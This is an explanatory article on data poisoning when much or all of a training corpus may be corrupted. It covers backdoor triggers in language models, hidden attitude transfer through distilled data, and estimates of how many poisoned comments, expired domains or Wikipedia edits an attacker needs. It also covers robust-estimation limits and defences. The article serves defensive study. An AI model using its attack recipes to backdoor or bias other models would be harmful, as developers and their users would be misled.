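# Defending against data poisoning when the whole training corpus is corrupted, and how exposure differs between large and small AI developers

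## Data poisoning and three ways a whole corpus can be corrupted

Data poisoning is the deliberate altering, adding or removing of training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. It happens before anyone uses the model, unlike attacks that trick a finished model with a crafted input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, image classifiers, malware detectors and the large language models behind chatbots. Most of this work assumes that the attacker reaches only part of the data. It is harder to say what a developer can still do when the attacker may have touched all of it.

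### How altered examples change a model

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights, which are set by a training algorithm. The algorithm runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. Whoever supplies the examples therefore influences how the model behaves.

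Training runs in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, uses a vast and varied body of data, much of it from the web, to give the model general knowledge. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less data, chosen for a particular purpose such as following instructions, refusing dangerous requests or reading X-rays. Each stage has its own corpus, meaning the full body of data for that stage. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that each stage gives an attacker another way in.

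A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is in the input. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a very simple one. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger string and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. They scattered these documents through otherwise normal pretraining corpora and trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. Models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal prose without it when the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

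If no clean document contains the trigger string, the other 99.99984% of the training data holds no evidence about what should follow it, and the model can learn that only from the attacker's text. This is an interpretation of the result, but it fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and very little on the amount of clean text around them. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests only if a trigger came with them. However, further training on clean data slowly weakened another of their backdoors, which switched the model from English to German.

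### What the attacker is after

The oldest aim of data poisoning is to make a model worse overall, and security researchers call attacks with this aim availability attacks. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes one against SpamBayes, an email filter. The attacker sends spam filled with words from legitimate mail, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts blocking real messages. NIST observes that the developer will usually notice such damage in the standard performance figures.

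A model with a hidden trigger, by contrast, does well on every test that doesn't include the trigger. The classic example in image recognition dates from 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed the labels on those pictures. The classifier then put any picture with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. Targeted poisoning is similar but uses no trigger, and changes the model's answer on a few inputs picked in advance.

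Poisoning can also change a model's attitudes broadly. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, made models favour the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan, Catholicism or Stalin, and measured the effect by asking 50 versions of a "name your favourite" question. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, made models favour one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, with poison that made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. They describe an attacker who uses the model to influence the people who will use it. After later fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one about ten times larger kept under 15%.

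The amount of data an attacker needs to poison seems to depend on the attack's aim. The gibberish backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Draganov and colleagues found that the share mattered in their fine-tuning experiments, where 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The two attacks differ in too many ways to support a general rule, and the company-preference result shows that a tiny share can produce a narrow bias. Still, the difference suggests why someone who wants to shift a model's attitudes, rather than only install a backdoor, might want to poison the whole dataset.

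### The usual assumption: a bad minority

Statisticians have worked on corrupted data since the 1960s, mostly with one picture in mind. A fraction ε of the data is bad and the remaining 1 − ε, the clean share α, is honest. *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning* (2019) writes this as a mixture,

p = (1 − ε) · p₀ + ε · q,

where p₀ is the honest distribution, q is whatever the corruption produces, and p is what the learner gets to sample from. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, set out a tougher version. Here the adversary looks at all n data points first and then replaces any εn of them with anything at all. Two conditions hold the adversary back: ε stays below one half, and the other points remain exactly as they were.

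Eleven thermometers in a room at 20 degrees all read 20. If an attacker changes one reading to 10,000, the average jumps to about 927, but the median (the middle value when the readings are in order) is still 20. The median works because most of the readings are still correct. An attacker who changes six of the eleven can set the median to any value.

Security researchers make the same assumption. NIST defines data poisoning as control over "a subset of the training data". Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, start with a clean dataset and add a small malicious one. The benchmark *PoisonForge* (2026) allows the attacker "a small budget" of examples in an otherwise benign fine-tuning set. *Robust Risk Minimization* quotes 1–10% outliers for routine datasets, but that range describes ordinary error and sloppy collection, so it doesn't show how much of the data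 a determined adversary could corrupt.

A developer can assume that most of its training examples are clean without knowing which ones are bad. With ten billion web pages, it cannot vouch for any particular page, but it may still be right that the great majority have not been tampered with. Total corruption begins when the developer can no longer rely on that clean majority, which can happen in at least three ways.

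### Three cases of total corruption

In the first case, total replacement, the attacker can replace every example with anything (ε = 1 and α = 0). A developer who downloads a finished dataset from a server that an intruder controls is in this position. The intruder may have changed very little, but the developer can't rely on that. In the thermometer example, all eleven readings could now be invented, and eleven invented readings of 25 look just like eleven honest readings from a warmer room. No calculation on the readings alone can tell the two apart, which is the intuition behind the formal impossibility proofs. Any defense therefore needs information from outside the corpus.

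The second case is bounded alteration. The attacker changes every example, but moves each one no further than a distance ρ, the perturbation bound. If xᵢ is the original example and x̃ᵢ the altered one, then ‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ρ for every i. No example is clean, yet every example is still close to a clean one, and that is a great deal more than total replacement leaves. Shift all eleven readings by at most half a degree and the average is off by at most half a degree. Pittas and Pensia state the general point for estimating an average: the error is of the order of ρ, and no method can do better, because the attacker could push every point the same way. (They limit the average shift in each direction, so a few of their points may move a long way. The per-example limit is stricter on the attacker.)

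Small changes to training data can do great harm. They shift an average only slightly, but they can change a trained neural network a lot. Goldblum and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered every image in a dataset, and models trained on it were useless on ordinary test images. Datasets built to have this effect are called unlearnable examples. The bound on the size of each change also makes more sense for images than for text. Pixel values can change by a tiny amount, but a word either changes or it doesn't, and changing one word (such as "not") may reverse the meaning of a sentence. For text, somebody has to decide what counts as a small distance before the definition means anything.

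Partial corruption and bounded alteration can occur together. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) models an attacker who can rewrite an ε-fraction of the data freely and shift the rest by ρ on average. Pittas and Pensia proved that, for estimating an average, a well-known family of outlier-resistant methods still works under an even stronger form of this attack when ε is small, with an extra error of order ρ. So a developer may still be able to learn from a corpus in which every example was altered, depending on how far the examples moved and what the developer wants to learn from them.

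The third case is a single compromised source, where one person, firm or model under the attacker's influence wrote every example. Today that source is most likely to be another AI model. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a larger and more capable one, to reproduce much of the teacher's skill at low cost. Draganov and colleagues built their datasets this way. They instructed a teacher to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer a standard set of 52,000 general prompts concisely. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. Students trained on the remaining answers, such as "A software intermediary" in reply to a request to explain what an API is, still became pro-British.

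Neither ε nor ρ describes this situation well. We could set ε = 1, since the source wrote everything, but that suggests arbitrary garbage, and the data here are mostly correct and useful. There is also no uncorrupted version from which to measure ρ, because nobody else ever answered those prompts for this dataset. In the thermometer version, all eleven readings come from a single instrument that runs warm by an unknown amount. The readings agree closely with one another, so taking more of them would not reveal the fault, but comparing them with a second thermometer would.

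### Saturating one corner of the corpus

An attacker can create any of these conditions locally without corrupting the whole corpus. Let ε_S be the attacker's share of the examples in some slice S, such as one language, one topic or one fine-tuning set. Suppose a corpus has ten million documents, 2,000 of them about a minor political party, and the attacker wrote 1,900 of those. Across the corpus, ε is 0.019%, far too low to cause problems for a method designed to handle a bad minority. But ε_S is 95% for documents about the party, and those are the most relevant documents when a user asks about it.

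The gibberish backdoor fits the same description, since the attacker may well have written 100% of the documents that contain the trigger. Subpopulation poisoning is the more general form, in which the attacker targets every input of a certain kind. According to NIST, the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the size of the subpopulation, so attacking a small group takes few of them, and researchers have proved an impossibility result for defences against this kind of poisoning.

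A fine-tuning set is the easiest part of the training data to corrupt completely because it is small. The 52,000 prompts in *Phantom Transfer* made up the entire fine-tuning set, but they would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. Papers differ on who could corrupt a whole fine-tuning set. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats the later training stages as out of reach for a stranger on the web, who can at most post pages and wait for a crawler. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations commonly get their instruction data from crowdsourcing or open-source communities and have trouble vetting it. Both can be right, depending on where a developer gets its fine-tuning data.

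### Large and small developers

A developer's exposure to data poisoning depends more on how it gets its data and models than on its headcount or revenue.

A large developer runs its own web crawls, buys data and pretrains models from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system this way at hundreds of millions of dollars. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, operates a crawler and buys datasets from third parties. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* also lists data-labelling services, paid contractors, users who opt in, and data that the company generates internally. Anthropic (2026) gives a crawling period of March 2024 to July 2026 for Claude Opus 5. Poisoned data could enter through any of these sources, but the company at least knows what they are.

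A small developer relies on public datasets, on open models (whose weights anyone may download), or on another model's outputs. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a team that adapted open image models to recognise British wildlife in camera-trap photographs. Such teams can keep up with the frontier quickly and cheaply, but only as long as larger organisations keep publishing weights on usable terms. They also inherit whatever those organisations' training data put into the weights. Distillation makes it even easier to build a capable model. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples, all generated by a single stronger model.

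Many developers fall between large and small. In interviews for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a member of BAAI, a Chinese research institute, said that its training data came from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, and the Pile, a ready-made public dataset. Such a group may pretrain from scratch, as large developers do, but on data that others collected. Large developers also train on synthetic text. A rich company that fine-tunes a downloaded model is a small developer for that project.

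Outsiders often cannot tell which description fits. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes criteria on how developers acquire their data, including by crawling, licensing and generating it with models. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, applied the index's criteria to the published documents for 27 open-weight releases. Five met the criterion on acquisition methods, and one met the criterion on public datasets. A small developer who builds on one of the other releases has little information for judging who might have altered the model's training data.

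## Estimating how much of a corpus an attacker can alter

To work out which case it faces, a developer has to estimate how much of its data an attacker could plausibly have changed. This is different from how much poisoned data an attack needs. A simple backdoor needs very little, so a corpus can be 99.999% clean and still produce a compromised model. But evidence that an attacker could plant a few hundred bad documents doesn't show that the same attacker could alter most of the corpus.

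### How little poison a backdoor needs

The finding that 250 documents can plant the gibberish backdoor comes from 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds.

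Larger models trained on more clean text, but 250 poisoned documents affected them at least as strongly as the smallest models, which suggests that the attack did not depend on the poisoned share of the corpus. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of what the model wrote next (roughly, how unpredictable the text is). At the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 for the smallest models and roughly 400 to 500 for the other three sizes. A rise of 50 already meant visibly worse writing. The larger models may have offset the extra clean text by learning more from each example.

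The charts Anthropic published with the study suggest why 100 documents failed. In the two largest model sizes, the effect began only after a model had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and in the smallest size it took 150 or more. The attack worked with 250 documents, but the true minimum is probably between 100 and 250.

The same pattern held in two other settings. For the backdoor that switches from English to German, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with very different shares reached about the same success rate after training on the same number of poisoned examples. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. For the backdoor that unlocks harmful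 requests, the team raised the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and the attack's success changed little.

Writing gibberish after a fixed string is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Anthropic also cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* later answered part of this by showing that a more complex behaviour survived clean later training in models of up to 4 billion weights. The behaviour still appeared some of the time when poison made up 0.0005% of the corpus, or about 500,000 of 100 billion tokens, which is close to the 420,000 poisoned tokens in the gibberish experiments.

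The figure of 250 may not apply to attacks with broader aims. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the general loss of quality as a function of the share of the corpus that is poisoned.

An attack that requires few documents can still be hard to carry out. Anthropic argues that writing 250 documents takes little effort, and that the attacker's main difficulty is getting the developer to include them in the training corpus.

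### From a web comment to a training corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of inclusion for one route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, follows a poisoned comment through three stages and multiplies the probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured).

For the first stage, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl for signs of a comment system and found one on 3.4%. They then replaced genuine comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages, without posting anything on real sites. The poisoned comments were short question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. A standard tool for extracting the main text from web pages kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.

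The last stage removed far more. The researchers used the filters behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together that makes about 5.5%. The whole chain is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of crawled pages.

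An attacker who tried pages at random, with about a 0.13% chance of success on each, would need about 186,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. But anyone can see whether a page has a comment section, so the attacker can try only pages that do. The chance of inclusion is then 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, which reduces the number of attempts to about 6,300. Only about 23% of pages with comments accept posts from people without an account, so the attacker has fewer pages to choose from or must do extra work to post on the others. Someone who automates the posting could still make either number of attempts.

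Combining the two studies this way may understate how many comments an attacker needs, because the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. If the attack depends on the amount of poisoned text rather than the number of poisoned documents, 250 comments would be far too few. Matching the 420,000 tokens in 250 of those documents would take about 8,400 surviving comments, and therefore about 6.2 million random attempts. The right number could lie anywhere between these estimates and probably varies by attack.

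How much poison reaches training also depends on its kind. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of the documents, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore protects well against the gibberish backdoor but much less against ordinary-looking propaganda.

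The first factor is the most useful for judging total corruption. Only 3.4% of the pages had a comment system, so an attacker who posted on all of them would leave 96.6% of the crawl unchanged. Because the filters discard most pages of every kind, the attacker's share of the finished corpus could be larger than 0.13%. If pages without comments pass the filters at the same rate, about 2.4% of the finished documents (3.4% × 71.9%) would contain a poisoned comment, though most of the text in those documents would not be poisoned.

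The estimate could be too high or too low. It is based on Common Crawl and one set of filters, while large developers run their own crawlers and filters. It also ignores moderators and spam protection, which would lower the first factor. The researchers tested whether an attacker could get more poison through by tailoring comments to the filters. They had a language model revise the poison over several rounds with feedback on what had got through, but survival did not improve significantly.

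A developer can repeat the calculation with its own crawl and filters, and for some routes the answer will be close to zero. Online advertising is one such route, even though anyone can buy space on many other people's websites at once. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because the advert itself loads only when a browser runs the page's code.

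### Expired domains and encyclopedia snapshots

Before anyone measured the comment route, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined datasets whose contents are publicly known. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. The publisher doesn't distribute the images, so each user downloads them from those addresses, sometimes years after the list was published. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it.

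At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the image datasets LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year by buying expired domains that had hosted some of the images. In a simulated attack on LAION-400M, 1,000 poisoned images (0.00025% of the dataset) were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Researchers also bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

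Even with unlimited money, an attacker buying lapsed domain names could have altered at most 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 6.48% of those in the oldest dataset in the study, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, through the regular snapshots it asks people to use instead of crawling the live site. Many training corpora include these snapshots. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit stays in a snapshot permanently if it is live when the article is copied. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit history to estimate that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of the English Wikipedia. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They doubted that a real attacker would poison that much, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans offenders.

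How much this matters depends on how much of the corpus is Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of that corpus. Wikipedia often makes up a much larger share of corpora in other languages. A multilingual version of Google's BERT was trained only on Wikipedia.

The remedy for lapsed domains is to publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. By the time Carlini and colleagues revised their paper, six datasets had started to include hashes of their images, and the researchers had added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

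Checking pictures against the originals also discards a lot of usable data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched the original. Website owners often resize and recompress pictures, and a strict check throws these out along with any poison. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back so that editors could clean it first. They estimated that lengthening the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

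A more basic limit is that a hash only shows that a file hasn't changed since the publisher computed the hash, so it can't detect poison that was already there. Carlini and colleagues assume throughout that the publisher is honest.

### Campaigns to feed crawlers bad data

Public campaigns to poison AI training data began in January 2026. The best known is Poison Fountain, a service that gives website owners an endless stream of flawed text and computer code to pass on to AI companies' crawlers. Its founders wrote that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they regard as a threat to humanity. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, noted at the launch that nobody knew how many sites would join or how easily companies would filter the material out.

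Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, downloaded 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. About 68% of those checked contained a real defect, such as an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. They found none of the defects they were looking for in the rest.

They then searched the Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026 and found 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own address. That is a tiny fraction of the billions of pages on the web, and well below the 250 documents that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor. Crawlers have probably collected more than this. AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers fetch, and nobody can find copies on other websites by searching for known text, because the service writes something new for every request. Still, one independently run site that passed on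 the material did not appear in Common Crawl.

Zhang and colleagues also put the service's output through several public filtering pipelines. A pipeline for computer code kept 93.6% of the flawed code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. That result assumes that somebody uploads the flawed code to GitHub or a similar site, because the pipeline doesn't take code from web pages. For text, the proportion kept was 0.1%, 13.0% or 50.8%, depending on the pipeline. Developers therefore can't count on filtering to remove such content, though the small number of captured documents is somewhat reassuring.

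Other activists run crawler traps, which generate endless mazes of pages to waste a crawler's time. Common Crawl stored 495 different pages from one trap, Nepenthes, in the same six months. When Zhang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb, a widely used pretraining corpus, for Nepenthes pages from 2025, they found one among more than 443 million documents.

They did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unmeasured. The amounts seen so far would probably have very little effect. Poison Fountain has no trigger and aims to make models worse in general. A near-constant number of documents is enough to plant a simple backdoor, but that is no reason to think a handful of buggy programs would lower a model's overall quality.

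The campaigns' public following is a poor guide to their reach. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that one Reddit group devoted to poisoning had attracted 46,000 followers since January. But Zhang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's developer had written more than half of the posts in the service's own Reddit group.

AI search tools read web pages when they answer a question, so a planted false story can mislead them without changing anybody's training data. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-written summary that said Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, traced this partly to a Reddit group that had been spreading a similar story about J.D. Vance, and partly to the AI combining its sources badly. The episode is therefore not evidence of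 data poisoning in the sense used here.

Publishers who block crawlers may affect the attacker's share of a corpus more than campaigns to poison crawled data do. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on the web corpus C4, which found that over 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources had completely blocked crawlers between 2023 and 2024. If careful publishers withdraw and attackers don't, the poisoned share of the pages still open to crawlers rises even if nobody adds a new one.

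### Where an attacker could reach everything

All the web routes above have something in common. The attacker adds material, or takes over a few places, and everything else stays as it was. If H is the number of honest documents and A is the number the attacker adds, the corrupted share is

ε = A / (A + H).

An attacker must add one document for every honest one to reach ε = 0.5, and 19 for every honest one to reach ε = 0.95. For a crawl with ten billion honest pages, reaching half would mean getting another ten billion pages past the crawler and the filters. Corrupting the entire open web this way is not realistic, because its pages have millions of separate owners and no attacker could change them all at once.

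The same formula gives a very different result for a small language. If only 20,000 honest pages in some language survive the filters, an attacker needs 380,000 pages to make up 95% of the pages in that language, and a language model can write them cheaply. Developers routinely delete duplicate pages, but that does little against text that is new each time. All 14 of the Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl were different. Graf and colleagues also expect saturation to be easier in languages with little text online. No one has demonstrated a flood on this scale, and a developer might well notice if a language suddenly had twenty times as many pages as the year before. But the obstacles here are effort and the risk of discovery, rather than the sheer volume of text needed to flood the whole web.

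A downloaded fine-tuning set is even more exposed, because the attacker doesn't have to outnumber other contributors. Anyone who gains control of the account that hosts it can rewrite every line, which is the case of total replacement. The developer can detect the change if it has a hash from before the intrusion, but probably can't if it first downloads the set afterwards.

A single supplier, whether a teacher model or a human, creates the same exposure without any break-in. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of such infiltration much less than that of attacks through the web.

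A developer can turn all this into a rough ceiling on ε by listing its sources, and multiplying each source's share of the corpus by the most that an attacker could change within it. Here is an invented example, using the 2.4% estimate for comments and the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia:

| Source | Share of corpus | Most an attacker could alter | Contribution to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 95% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
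| English Wikipedia | 1% | 6.5% | 0.07% |
| One text supplier | 4% | 100% | 4% |

The total is about 6.3%, most of it from the supplier, which provides only 4% of the data. This may overstate the exposure, because a single attacker is unlikely to exploit every route at once, but it may also understate it, because it counts only the routes the developer has thought of. The developer should also calculate the total separately for each training stage and for any language or topic it cares about. If it fine-tunes on only the supplier's text, ε at that stage could be 1, however clean the pretraining corpus is.

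For a developer that relies on Common Crawl's copy of the web, the 2.4% in the first row holds only if the archive itself is secure. An outsider who posts on websites can reach only a small part of that copy, but an intruder who could rewrite the archive's files could reach all of it. According to Graf and colleagues, the archive supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb.

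## Working out how large a corrupted share a learner can survive

Once a developer has a ceiling on ε, the share of its data that an attacker could have altered, it needs to know whether any learner still works at that level. A learner is any procedure that turns data into an answer, from taking an average to training a neural network. How much corruption it can survive depends heavily on what it is supposed to learn, and the simplest case is estimating a single number.

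### One hundred readings of the same quantity

Suppose we have 100 readings of a quantity whose true value is 10, and every honest reading is exactly 10. An attacker changes some of the readings to 1,000.

| Readings changed | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 109 | 10 |
| 49 | 495.1 | 10 |
| 51 | 514.9 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

As with the eleven thermometers, one false reading among 100 is enough to spoil the mean, while the median holds until 50 are false. The median of 100 readings is halfway between the 50th and 51st in order, so with exactly 50 false readings it jumps to 505.

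Real readings vary, so an attacker can shift the median a little. If the honest readings lie between 9 and 11, the attacker's 49 high readings can push the median to the top of that range but not past it.

*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) defines the breakdown point of an estimate as the smallest proportion of corrupted observations that can push the estimate to infinity. It is 1/n for the mean of n readings and one half for the median. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives the exact maximum as (n + 1)/2, rounded down, then divided by n. For 100 readings, that is 50 out of 100. This limit applies to every method whose answer rises by c when c is added to all the readings, so no such method can have a higher breakdown point than the median.

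### Why the limit is one half

Suppose a developer receives 50 readings of 10 and 50 readings of 1,000. The true value may be 10, and the attacker replaced 50 honest readings with 1,000. Or the true value may be 1,000, and the attacker replaced 50 honest readings with 10. The developer has the same 100 numbers in both cases, so any method gives the same answer in both. That answer must be at least 495 away from the truth in one of them. If the attacker uses a number larger than 1,000, the error can grow without limit. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the average error is still at least 495 in one of the cases.

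*Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) proves a general version of this result and points out how to get around it. The argument assumes that 10 and 1,000 are equally believable. If the developer already knows that the quantity lies between 0 and 20, it can restrict its estimate to that range, and no amount of corruption can make the answer arbitrarily wrong. The breakdown point is then technically 100%, but that doesn't make the estimate useful, since a method that ignores the data and always answers 7 also has a breakdown point of 100%. An attacker who controls all 100 readings can still put the restricted estimate anywhere between 0 and 20.

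Davies and Gather also note that a bad majority isn't always fatal. If a few honest points lie very close to a straight line and the other 99% are noise, it may be possible to find the line. But this relies on the noise being noise. An adversary could supply a second straight line. (A later section covers learning from a corrupted majority with the help of a few trusted examples.)

### Learning a rule takes cleaner data

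A median that survives 49% corruption might suggest that a classifier can too. In general it can't, if the developer wants high accuracy. Kearns and Li proved the standard limit in 1993 for what theorists call malicious noise. Each time the learner asks for a training example, the attacker gets a chance, with probability ε, to substitute any input with any label. If the developer wants an error rate below e, no learner can guarantee it once

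ε ≥ e / (1 + e).

For a target error of 10%, the limit is 9.1% corruption, and for a target of 1%, it is 0.99%. So the corrupted share has to be slightly smaller than the error the developer will accept.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the full proof, which again uses two cases that produce the same data. For example, a company might train a spam filter on email that is 90% ordinary messages and 10% newsletters. Two possible rules agree about the ordinary messages, but only one treats newsletters as spam. The company collects 1,100 training emails, and an attacker can replace one in eleven, or 100. The remaining 1,000 consist of 900 ordinary messages and 100 correctly labeled newsletters. The attacker replaces the other 100 with newsletters that have the wrong label.

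The filter's training data now contain 100 newsletters marked as spam and 100 marked as legitimate, and they would contain exactly the same if the other rule were true. The filter has to use one rule, and if it uses the wrong one, it misclassifies 10% of email. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

The one-half limit still applies here, within a small part of the data. The attacker controls only 9% of the training set but 50% of the newsletters. This is the saturated slice described earlier, and it explains why corruption damages accuracy so much more easily than it damages a median. An attacker who can choose the inputs will put all the corrupted examples into whichever rare group would harm the developer most if the model got it wrong.

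The limit rises sharply if the attacker loses that freedom. Diochnos contrasts malicious noise with an attacker who can change only the labels of randomly chosen examples. Such an attacker could mislabel about 9% of the newsletters, leaving a large correct majority. With enough data, a learner facing this attacker can reach any accuracy as long as the corrupted share is below one half.

The filter could also toss a coin for each newsletter. It would then get half of them wrong under either rule, so its error would be 5% instead of 10%. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that this works in general and with a reasonable amount of data. The best error a learner can guarantee is ε/(1 − ε) if it must give a fixed answer to each input, and half of that if it may randomise. At 10% corruption, those are 11.1% and 5.6%. The guaranteed error reaches 50%, which is no better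 than guessing between two classes, when ε is one third for a learner that gives fixed answers and one half for one that randomises.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the limit in another form, 2e/(1 + 2e), which is 16.7% for a target error of 10%. Solving Blanc's formula for randomised answers gives the same expression, so the two versions are compatible.

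Data poisoning is often worse than malicious noise, because the attacker can choose which honest examples to destroy. If two rules disagree on 20% of inputs, an attacker who controls 10% of the data can relabel half of the disputed examples, so that both rules fit the data equally well. The best error a learner can guarantee is then 20% if its predictions are fixed and 15% if they are randomised. Blanc shows that this falls to 10% if the learner also has a sample of unlabelled inputs that the attacker couldn't touch.

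### Certifying a filter in advance

These limits cover the worst possible data. Real datasets may be easier to defend, and researchers use certified defences to try to measure how much easier, by proving a guarantee against every attack up to a stated size. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), the developer removes outliers and then trains on what is left. The filter rejects an example if it lies too far from the centre of its class, or too far out along the line joining the centres of the two classes. The attacker can add examples but can't alter the existing ones.

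To find the worst attack, the researchers start with an untrained model and, among the examples that would pass the filter, look for the one the model gets most wrong. They add this example to the attack, adjust the model, and repeat. The procedure produces a concrete attack and an upper limit on the damage that any attack of the same size could do.

The ceiling depends on two assumptions. The dataset must be large enough that the model's loss (its measured error) on clean training data is close to its loss on new data, and the filter must not discard so many unusual but honest examples that the model changes noticeably. The mathematics also requires a simple model, such as the linear classifiers in the experiments, so the ceiling would not be valid for a neural network.

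Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter an unrealistic advantage by supplying the true class centres, computed from clean data. On a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the attacks they tried raised the error to no more than 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The certified ceiling on the error was 7%. A classifier that judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive was far more vulnerable. Adding 3% poison, or 750 fake reviews alongside 25,000 real ones, raised its error from 12% to 23%.

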